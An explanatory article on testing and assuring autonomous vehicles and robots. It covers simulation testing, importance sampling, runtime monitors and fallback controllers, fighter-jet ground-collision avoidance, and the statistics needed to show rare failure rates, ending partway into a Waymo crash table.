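A search can show that a car fails in some situation, but not how often it would fail on the road. The combination of gap, speed and braking in the table might occur every day in a large city or almost never. Simulating ordinary traffic would eventually show how often the car fails, but crashes are too rare for this to be practical. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Michigan records in which human drivers crashed about three times per million miles.

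Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulation and then corrects for the exaggeration. The estimated crash rate is:

*R* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of simulated cut-ins, and *c*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if cut-in *x*ᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Cut-in *x*ᵢ has probability *p* in real traffic and *q* in the test. The more the test overrepresents a situation, the less each crash in it counts.

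Suppose 1 cut-in in 10,000 is very tight in real traffic, and the testers simulate 1,000 cut-ins, half of them tight. Of the 500 tight ones, 100 end in a crash, and none of the others do. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. In ordinary simulated traffic, the testers would need about 5 million cut-ins to see 100 crashes and get a similarly precise estimate.

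A plain search gives no such estimate because it does not draw its cases with known probabilities. It chooses each case based on the result of the last one, so the share of runs that end in a crash mostly reflects how good the search is at finding crashes.

The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if crashes also happen in situations the testers seldom simulate. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because its camera misses grey cars at dusk. The true rate is then about 0.00012, six times the estimate. But the 500 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the testers would have no reason to doubt their result. The estimate also depends on *p*. If tight cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as the testers assumed, crashes in them are twice as common too.

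Choosing a good *q* is hard when many vehicles can move in many ways. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) proposed "deep importance sampling" to address this. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles through trial and reward to make dangerous manoeuvres. This can speed up testing by orders of magnitude, and the weights still correct for the added danger.

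Liu, Feng and colleagues have since applied accelerated testing to Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for level 4 driving. They ran it in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan with six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. They estimated a rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The runs also exposed faults nobody had been looking for. For instance, the program stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem its developers fixed after hearing about it.

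The same team separately tested the program on 14 driving skills. For the cut-in test, they took realistic gaps and relative speeds from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, then graded each combination by how hard a car must brake to avoid a collision. Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases but overreacted in 81% of them. It passed the tests for only 6 of the 14 skills, and it hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Testing only cut-ins might have revealed no faults, even though the program crashes every 332 miles.

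### Eight driving programs in critical situations

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) dealt with the problem of unavoidable collisions by calculating in advance which situations a car can handle. One of the programs they tested was Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu. Suppose Apollo is waiting at a yield sign in front of a junction 20 metres wide. It takes 5.0 seconds to cross from a standstill, reaching 8.4 metres per second, and then needs about 13 metres to stop. During the crossing, a car on the main road travelling at the limit of 80 kilometres an hour covers 111 metres.

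Apollo can therefore cross safely if the approaching car is at least 111 metres away and the road beyond the junction is clear for at least 13 metres. Otherwise, it may have to wait. Li and colleagues concentrated their test cases around limits like these, because that is where the software has to switch from waiting to crossing. They chose only cases with at least one safe course of action. They also had the software under test drive every moving vehicle, so nobody could blame a crash on other, badly written driving software.

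They tested Apollo, Autoware, and the programs supplied with two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL.

| Manoeuvre | Test cases | Cases with a defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 16.7% |
| Changing lane | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50.2% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 34.8% |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27.3% |

A defect could be a collision, a blocked road, a broken traffic rule or a software failure. Apollo's software failed 667 times during lane changes, and these failures made up more than half of its lane-change defects. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it did not change lane in any of its 381 cases.

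Li and colleagues deliberately looked where failures were likely and did not weight the cases by how common they are, so the 27.3% is not a failure rate for ordinary traffic. The programs they tested were also open-source, and they acknowledge that companies may build theirs with much more care. They respond that their results agree with what people have observed on real roads. That agreement supports testing commercial software in the same way, but it is no reason to expect the same percentages.

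Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, repeated the exercise with InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. In these programs, neural networks turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into driving commands, with little or none of the usual division into separate modules. The team ran each case five times because the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation. The programs drove slowly, with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 metres per second, so the tests may have missed faults that appear only at higher speeds.

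Each of the four programs failed a test case that was easier than one it had passed. In one merging test, with a car approaching from 15 metres away and a stationary car 40 metres beyond the merging point, InterFuser merged safely in all five runs. When the stationary car was 240 metres away, which should be easier, one run in five ended in a crash.

That result alone could be luck. If the program crashed 20% of the time in both cases, it would still have about a one in three chance of five clean runs in the harder case. A lane-change test is more convincing. With a stationary car 320 or 400 metres ahead in the next lane, InterFuser waited safely in all five runs at each distance. At 360 metres, it hit the approaching car in all five.

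This is the evidence behind Sifakis's complaint that driving software behaves inconsistently in simulation. Among the four modular programs, only Apollo had shown this kind of inconsistency. The comparison favours modular design, but with four programs of each type, the difference may partly reflect how well particular teams built them.

### How the choice of tests changes the ranking

Developers have ranked end-to-end driving programs on the CARLA Leaderboard, where a simulated car drives set routes and receives a score. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

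The score does not depend on who caused a crash. Li and colleagues examined 104 accidents in the Leaderboard's normal traffic and found that background vehicles had caused 25 of them. Transfuser ranked second overall even though it caused more accidents in normal traffic than any other program. The Leaderboard recorded no merging accidents for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, but all three had them in the critical tests.

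However, the critical tests missed a basic fault. InterFuser and MILE performed almost correctly in the traffic-light tests, where the light turned yellow just as the run began, but further checks showed that both programs would drive through a light that was already red. They may have seemed to judge yellow lights well only because they did not respect traffic lights. Li and colleagues accept this as a limitation of testing only critical situations.

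### What fraction of situations was tried

Coverage is the fraction of relevant situations that a set of tests includes. For ordinary software, testers can count the lines of code that ran. This count is of little use for a neural network, because the same calculations run for every image. Zheng and colleagues add that accuracy, variety of inputs and the share of neurons activated provide limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

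Measuring test coverage by counting situations is also difficult. Ten parameters with ten values each already give ten billion test cases, and a street has far more parameters. Sifakis and Harel point out that nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios from which to calculate the fraction tested. They suggest grouping scenarios that should have the same result, so that one test can represent each group.

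Li and colleagues reduce the number of situations in a similar way. They divide a journey into stretches of road, merges and crossings, and argue that a car that handles each type safely will handle the whole journey safely. Within each type, a car that passes the hardest case should not need testing on the easier ones. This would greatly reduce the amount of testing, but it relies on the car behaving consistently. In InterFuser's lane-change tests, for example, a tester who had stopped at 320 metres would have missed the crashes at 360.

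Testers can also measure coverage against accident records. The types of collision in Liu and colleagues' 14 skills account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. However, testing one version of a collision type does not cover every crash of that type. Records of human accidents are also of little use for finding mistakes that only machines make. LMDrive, for example, often turned right at junctions when its route went straight ahead, and sometimes then drove onto the pavement.

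Li and colleagues propose a sensible way to check any measure of coverage. Two sets of tests with equal coverage should give a system roughly the same score, and if the scores differ widely, the measure has left out something important.

### Whether simulated miles count as real miles

Companies have often cited the distance their software has driven in simulation. Sifakis and Harel object that a low risk per simulated mile does not establish safety, because some simulated miles test the software far more than others. A billion miles on an empty motorway would reveal less than a few hundred difficult merges. Anyone who relies on simulated miles therefore has to explain how those miles relate to real ones.

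Importance sampling partly addresses the objection by weighting each simulated event according to how much it should count. But the accuracy of the weights depends on how accurately the underlying model represents real traffic, and events in the simulator must also turn out as they would on the road.

Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model by filling the simulated Mcity with human drivers only. These simulated drivers crashed at a rate of 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's. Such agreement with crash records is much better evidence of a model's accuracy than realistic graphics are. The team had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

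The check covers only human drivers among other human drivers. A simulator could reproduce their crash rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about Autoware.Universe, because people may react differently to a hesitant robotaxi and the simulated cameras and brakes may not behave like real ones. Autoware.Universe's estimated crash rate is 1,000 times the human rate, so a moderate error would not change the conclusion. The same error would matter much more for a car that seemed slightly safer than a person.

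Some newer simulators learn how road users behave from recordings instead of relying on hand-written rules. TeraSim, the simulator behind the Mcity results, generates traffic from models built on large sets of real driving data. This traffic can include habits that no programmer would think to add, such as edging forward before a light changes. But recordings contain few crashes, so the models have the least data on the situations that matter most. Simulators that also generate camera images may never produce the image that would confuse the car, a weakness they share with the network that generated taxiway pictures.

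Zheng and colleagues propose using large AI models to help write scenarios too, with independent checks on their output. This could make testing broader and cheaper, but it would not make the simulated physics or traffic more accurate.

### From the simulator to the physical machine

The tests of driving software show how much a simulation can leave out. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave the four modular programs the positions and speeds of nearby objects directly, so the tests could not show whether a camera would miss a pedestrian. They also removed random variation from the programs to make results repeatable, so the software they tested differed slightly from the version other people use. They warn that some programs assume unrealistically strong acceleration or braking, which makes difficult situations look easier than they are.

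Physical tests include these effects, but they are slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln fitted with Autoware.Universe on the Mcity track. The Tesla passed tests of two skills, one involving a vehicle and the other a pedestrian or similar road user. The Lincoln's runs showed that its software should do more to avoid dangerous situations. The team presents these tests as a demonstration that the method works on a track. There were too few tests to confirm the simulated crash rate.

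Robotics researchers vary widely in how much they test on hardware. Among the case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, one team checked the distance between a robot and a human worker only in a simulated warehouse. Another combined laboratory flights of a mine-inspection drone with simulated mines, and the debris-catching arm was tested both physically and in simulation. The workshop's organisers picked these examples to stimulate discussion, so they do not show what share of robotics research is tested on real machines.

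One of the case studies used proof, simulation and physical experiments on the same task. A robot called BERT 2, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. The robot must let go of a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. If it lets go too early, the leg falls, and if it never lets go, the person cannot finish the table.

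Each method can catch mistakes that the others miss. If each of the three conditions is either true or false, there are eight combinations, and a model checker can confirm that the robot releases the leg in only one of them. A simulation can add movement and timing, for example by having the person look away just before the release. A physical trial can reveal that the pressure sensor registers a light touch as a firm grip, in which case the engineers would need to correct the model behind their proof.

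Agreement between proof, simulation and physical testing is stronger evidence than three results from one method, because different methods are less likely to share an error. But if all three use the same specification, they can all miss an error in it. For example, a person might look at the leg, touch it in the right place and squeeze it without being ready to take its weight. The robot could then drop the leg despite having passed the proof, the simulation and any physical test that checks only those three conditions.

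## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Proofs, simulations and physical trials take place before a system goes into service, so they cover only the situations that engineers imagined or happened to test. The usual way of handling the remaining risks, as Sifakis and Harel describe it, is to list the hazards, then build a way to detect each one, contain its effects and recover from it. This also depends on engineers foreseeing the hazards. It suits an aircraft or a factory, where most hazards are failures of known parts, but the list of possible hazards on a city street is open-ended.

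In runtime assurance, engineers choose a few properties that must hold whatever goes wrong, such as "the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle", and a runtime monitor checks them while the system operates. The monitor does not have to identify the cause of the danger, which might be a software bug, a misread sign or something nobody anticipated.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this also makes updates easier. The safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so a company can retrain a neural network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller.

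### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Its main controller, often a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The other parts are a trusted monitor, a switch, and a fallback controller simple enough to verify. In a car, the fallback might do nothing except brake hard in its lane. Each cycle has the same steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
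2. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the car safe if the car followed this command until the next check.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motor, brakes and steering. If not, the switch passes on the fallback's command instead.
4. Once the danger is over, the switch returns control to the main controller.

If the fallback returns control too soon, the main controller may accelerate straight back into danger, making the car jerk as control switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the fallback in charge until the system meets a set condition, such as the car having stopped. Sifakis and Harel use the name Simplex more narrowly, for designs that shut the system down after switching to the fallback.

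### When the switch has to happen

Suppose a car is moving at speed *v* toward a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. After the monitor signals danger, there is a delay *τ* before the brakes take hold, and they then slow the car at rate *b*. The car covers *vτ* during the delay and *v*²/2*b* while braking, so it can stop in time only if:

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/2*b*

A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay covers 2 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking. It must therefore switch to the fallback controller at least 12 metres from the obstacle. If it switches at 11 metres, it has only 9 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. At 20 m/s, it must switch at least 44 metres from the obstacle.

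The monitor has to check whether the fallback controller could still prevent a collision, because waiting to detect the collision itself would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

The 12-metre figure also depends on the monitor checking continuously and the car's speed staying constant during the delay. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car could be 12.5 metres away at one check and 11.5 at the next, so the threshold has to be 13 metres. If the main controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the monitor signals danger, the car needs about 13.3 metres. Without that acceleration, but on a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 22 metres.

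For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to work out such a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current position and check that it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

### When the monitor shares the main controller's perception

Suppose the car's camera software misses a stationary obstacle once in 1,000 approaches. If the monitor gets *d* from the same software, it will calculate that the road is clear, and the car will drive on. The monitor would still catch a planning mistake, but it gives no protection against this one. In general:

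*P*(both fail) = *P*(main controller fails) × *P*(monitor fails, given that the main controller has failed)

If the monitor shares the main controller's perception system, it misses every obstacle the controller misses, so both fail once in 1,000 approaches. Multiplying their separate failure rates would wrongly give one in a million, because it treats the failures as independent. Assuming that two sensing systems never fail together in fog is the same mistake.

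Giving the monitor its own camera may help less than the cameras' individual miss rates suggest. Suppose each camera misses one obstacle in ten when the sun is low and none at other times, and 1% of approaches to an obstacle happen in low sun. Each camera then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in low sun are independent, both cameras miss the same obstacle in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of approaches, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

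A monitor that uses radar would probably do better, because low sun does not affect radar. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite a similar lesson from nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program contain the same faults, so the established defence is to use different designs.

### Monitors generated from specifications

Software can generate a monitor from a temporal-logic formula, as it does for checking simulated drives. The monitor checks only the current run, so it needs far less computation than a model checker. However, it can't confirm an "always" property while the system is still running, because a violation could still occur.

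*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the robot arm for catching space debris. The arm has to grip a dead rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. One requirement was that the gripper be near the chosen point whenever it closes. The resulting monitor checks the gripper's position when it closes and reports a permanent violation if it is not near that point.

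The team ran monitors for eight requirements on records from a simulator and from a laboratory testbed, where a second robot arm made the target move as if it were weightless. They then reduced the grip to 40 newtons, below the required minimum of 100. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for grip and pulling distance reported violations.

This was only one injected fault, so it does not show how many other faults the monitors would miss. The monitors also read the records after each run ended. In those records, the arm lost its target right after the low grip reading, so a live monitor might have had very little time to prevent the loss.

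The physical tests revealed more about the requirements themselves. The original requirement was a grip of 180 newtons, which the simulated gripper achieved. The real gripper had a maximum of 180 newtons and could not always reach it. A safety mode in the real arm also shortened the pull. The team changed the permitted grip to between 100 and 180 newtons and reduced the minimum pull by a third. Correcting an unrealistic requirement is sensible, but fitting requirements to whatever the hardware can do is risky, and someone still has to show that 100 newtons will hold a real rocket motor in orbit.

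### Shields around learned policies

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, which a program develops through trial and reward. Trial and error can wreck a real machine, so researchers sometimes apply runtime assurance to the policy during training. Hobbs and colleagues note that people often call this a shield.

For example, a car might be 13.5 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 10 m/s and choosing an action every tenth of a second. If it coasts, it will be 12.5 metres away at the next choice and can still stop, so the shield allows coasting. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it will be slightly closer than that and moving at 10.3 m/s. It would then need almost 12.7 metres to stop, so the shield blocks this action.

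Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that replace an unsafe command with the safe command closest to the main controller's. Here, such a filter might only reduce the acceleration instead of braking fully. This makes the ride smoother, but the filter needs a way to identify safe commands, and that is harder than checking whether one fixed manoeuvre will succeed.

Shields can also distort training. If the rewards don't depend on how often the shield intervenes, the policy may never learn to brake by itself. It would then rely entirely on the shield, and any gap in the shield could cause a crash.

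### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the main controller's inputs instead of its commands. They calculate how much a camera image differs from the images used in training, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Such a monitor could warn of snow, for example, when the training images show only dry roads.

A detector that seems accurate can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, and that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million images, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. At ten images a second, the car would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row would also help,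 although consecutive errors are often linked, as on the taxiway.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A strange roadside advertisement may trigger an alarm, while the network misses a pedestrian in an image that looks ordinary. The network's own confidence estimates are an alternative, but Grosvenor and colleagues cite research showing that they get worse as conditions move away from the training data, which is when a warning is most useful.

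### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The strongest evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft, where the main controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level, pulled up, and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

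According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system relies on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. Neither depends on what the pilot perceives, so the monitor keeps working when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

The timing was difficult to get right because pilots are likely to turn the system off if it keeps interrupting them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers ranked their principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. To find out what counted as impeding, the designers had pilots fly toward the ground, pull up at their own comfort limit, and rate their anxiety. This showed how late the system had to intervene for pilots to accept it. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment at which a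 full-strength recovery would clear the ground.

That leaves little room for delay. At the rate the student's aircraft was falling, every tenth of a second cost about 90 feet.

In development tests that ended in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The manufacturer's undated page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would also get the system.

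These saves are convincing because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The 98% that Lyons and colleagues mention was a design target, based on past accidents. There is much less evidence about unwanted activations. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it had proved able to avoid false alarms, but the study did not measure how often false alarms happen.

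Auto-GCAS shows pilots two arrows that move together as an automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that this cue could change how pilots fly on operations. If they take more risks, some of the safety benefit will disappear.

A driverless car has a harder problem than Auto GCAS because it must avoid moving pedestrians whose positions can't be mapped in advance, and the right response depends on the situation. Auto GCAS avoids fixed, mapped terrain, and the same roll and pull-up works in most dives.

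The fighter record also provides little evidence about learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA have since begun flying F-16s modified for control by AI agents. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes these flights as supervised by humans. They are weak evidence about how well an automatic fallback would perform, because a person stands ready to take over.

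### When there is no safe response

The most serious objection to runtime assurance is that detecting a problem is much easier than deciding how to respond. Leahy and colleagues imagine a monitor that detects that a car's brakes have weakened. The car could start braking earlier, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. The monitor cannot choose between these options, and engineers have to verify whichever one they build in.

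Stopping a car is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. The 12-metre rule protects the car from what is in front of it, but not from a lorry behind. Pulling over can be worse. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged them as it pulled over. A care robot that freezes while lifting someone out of bed leaves that person hanging in the air. The debris-catching arm has no obvious fallback either, because letting go of a slipping rocket motor could send it drifting toward the spacecraft.

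Some machines cannot stop, so they need another fallback. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft could circle in a safe area, and a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit. For a drone that inspects underground mines, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a fallback that retraces the drone's path and lands it after a failure such as losing its signal. The drone has to do this without satellite positioning while avoiding the walls. A fallback this complicated is itself an autonomous system, and engineers may struggle to verify it.

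The best approach is to make sure a safe response exists before the system needs it. For example, a car could wait to enter a level crossing until there is room for it on the far side, so that it never has to stop on the tracks. Hobbs and colleagues call this always having a plan B. It works for dangers that engineers can foresee, but it requires them to list some of the hazards in advance, which runtime assurance was supposed to avoid. It also fails if a fault disables the fallback itself, as a complete loss of braking would.

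### Foundation models in robots and vehicles

Several proposals from 2026 would use runtime assurance to contain foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. These include language models; vision-language models, which also take images; and vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. With a vision-language-action model, a person could tell a robot to clear the table without programming each step.

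In Zheng and colleagues' plan, foundation models help interpret the scene and propose actions but do not control the machine directly. A Simplex-style layer can switch to a verified controller if the system breaks a safety constraint. Zheng and colleagues also want learned components to provide more than a label. For example, a component that reports a pedestrian should include its evidence, the pedestrian's position, how long the information stays valid and how uncertain it is. The component should report "unknown" if conditions fall outside what it can handle.

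This is a research agenda rather than a tested design, and the perception problem remains. Foundation models would help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relationships. A monitor that checks this description will miss any pedestrian the models left out. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the description, and say that engineers should not treat it as unquestionable truth. The monitor would therefore still need a separate sensor.

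Grosvenor and colleagues go further, holding that language models should have no role in automating consequential safety decisions. In GURU, their company's system, learned components propose actions, fixed rules check them against hard limits, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the final decision. They reject using one model to check another's output if the two are likely to miss the same errors. Their strongest results come from engineering simulations and tracking objects in orbit, and they tested teams of aircraft in simulation. The results therefore give much stronger support for this division of labour in technical work than for using it to keep a household robot or a car safe.

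Physical limits are the easiest to enforce, because a monitor can stop a robot arm from moving too fast or pressing too hard without information about the task. But a kitchen robot could pour bleach into a kettle without exceeding any limit on speed or force. To prevent this, the monitor would have to identify the bleach and use the fact that people drink from kettles. At present, the foundation model that the monitor is supposed to check is the component most likely to be able to do this.

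## Operating records and the statistics of rare accidents

Proofs, simulations and monitors all depend on someone describing the world correctly in advance. An operating record counts what went wrong in service, including in situations nobody described. But serious accidents are rare, so a record can look excellent and still be too short to prove much.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers *n* miles and nobody dies. If the true rate is *p* deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean run is about e^(−*pn*). To rule out a rate as high as *p* with confidence *C*, the run must be long enough to bring this chance down to 1 − *C*:

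*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the distance human drivers travel per death.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing with the same confidence that a system meets Sifakis's standard for safety-critical systems, one failure in 100 million hours, would take about 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a thousand machines running continuously.

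These figures are minimums because they assume nobody dies. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to answer harder questions with 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than human drivers', given a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
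| Its rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Its rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower, the same chance would require 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not show that autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a commercial fleet can build up a useful injury record long before a useful death record.

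### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Software engineers had met this problem decades earlier, in systems such as aircraft controls. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined the available ways of showing that software almost never fails. Testing takes too long, and models that extrapolate from how quickly developers are finding and fixing faults cannot demonstrate such low failure rates either. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate them.

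Running without failure for a time is, by itself, weak evidence that a system will do so for much longer. Suppose an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor should give it even odds of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in 100,000 of surviving another 100 million hours.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in 1993. They also ruled out an apparent way around it, which was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them side by side. This helps much less if the versions tend to fail together, as two cameras can in low sun. Confirming by experiment that their failures are independent enough would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

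According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard for safety-related electronics highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but says elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Starting with some confidence

Assessors usually have evidence about a system from proofs, simulations and track tests before it drives its first mile. Bayesian inference combines this earlier evidence with the operating record. Full Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can do honestly for a new kind of machine. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

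Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate, *p*. The least favourable way to complete this belief is to put the whole 90% at exactly *p*/100 and the other 10% just above *p*. The odds that the car is safer than human drivers start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. A clean run of *n* miles multiplies the odds by e^(0.99*pn*), so the car needs:

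*n* = ln(19/9) / 0.99*p* ≈ 69 million miles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports the same 69 million miles, compared with 275 million without prior evidence. The reduction depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most *p*/100 | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
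| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The bottom row shows that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no operating record at all, so the method moves much of the burden of proof onto the earlier evidence. A hundredth of the human rate is one death in about 9 billion miles, and it is hard to see how today's simulations or proofs could justify 90% confidence that a system is that safe.

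The method also requires far more miles if anyone dies. If one person dies during the 69 million miles, the odds that the car has the lower rate fall by a factor of 100, because a death is 100 times less likely at that rate. Confidence drops from 95% to 16%, and the car needs about 496 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to return to 95%. The fully cautious calculation gives even less confidence, because the least favourable prior changes too. For a case with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* found that the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

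All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial, but on real roads conditions such as fog usually persist from one mile to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to cases where a failure on one run makes a failure on the next more or less likely. The miles must also come from a single version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, but robotaxi companies update theirs regularly.

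### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record for driverless cars. Its researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers as the miles have accumulated. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million miles and reported 85% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.41 per million miles, or only about three crashes in total.

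*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by much the same team, extended this to 56.7 million miles through January 2025. That was enough to show statistically significant reductions in crashes with serious injuries and to compare 11 types of crash separately. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

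Waymo's latest figures, published in September, run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) noted that the company also stated its results as a number of crashes avoided for the first time.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
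|---|---|---|---|
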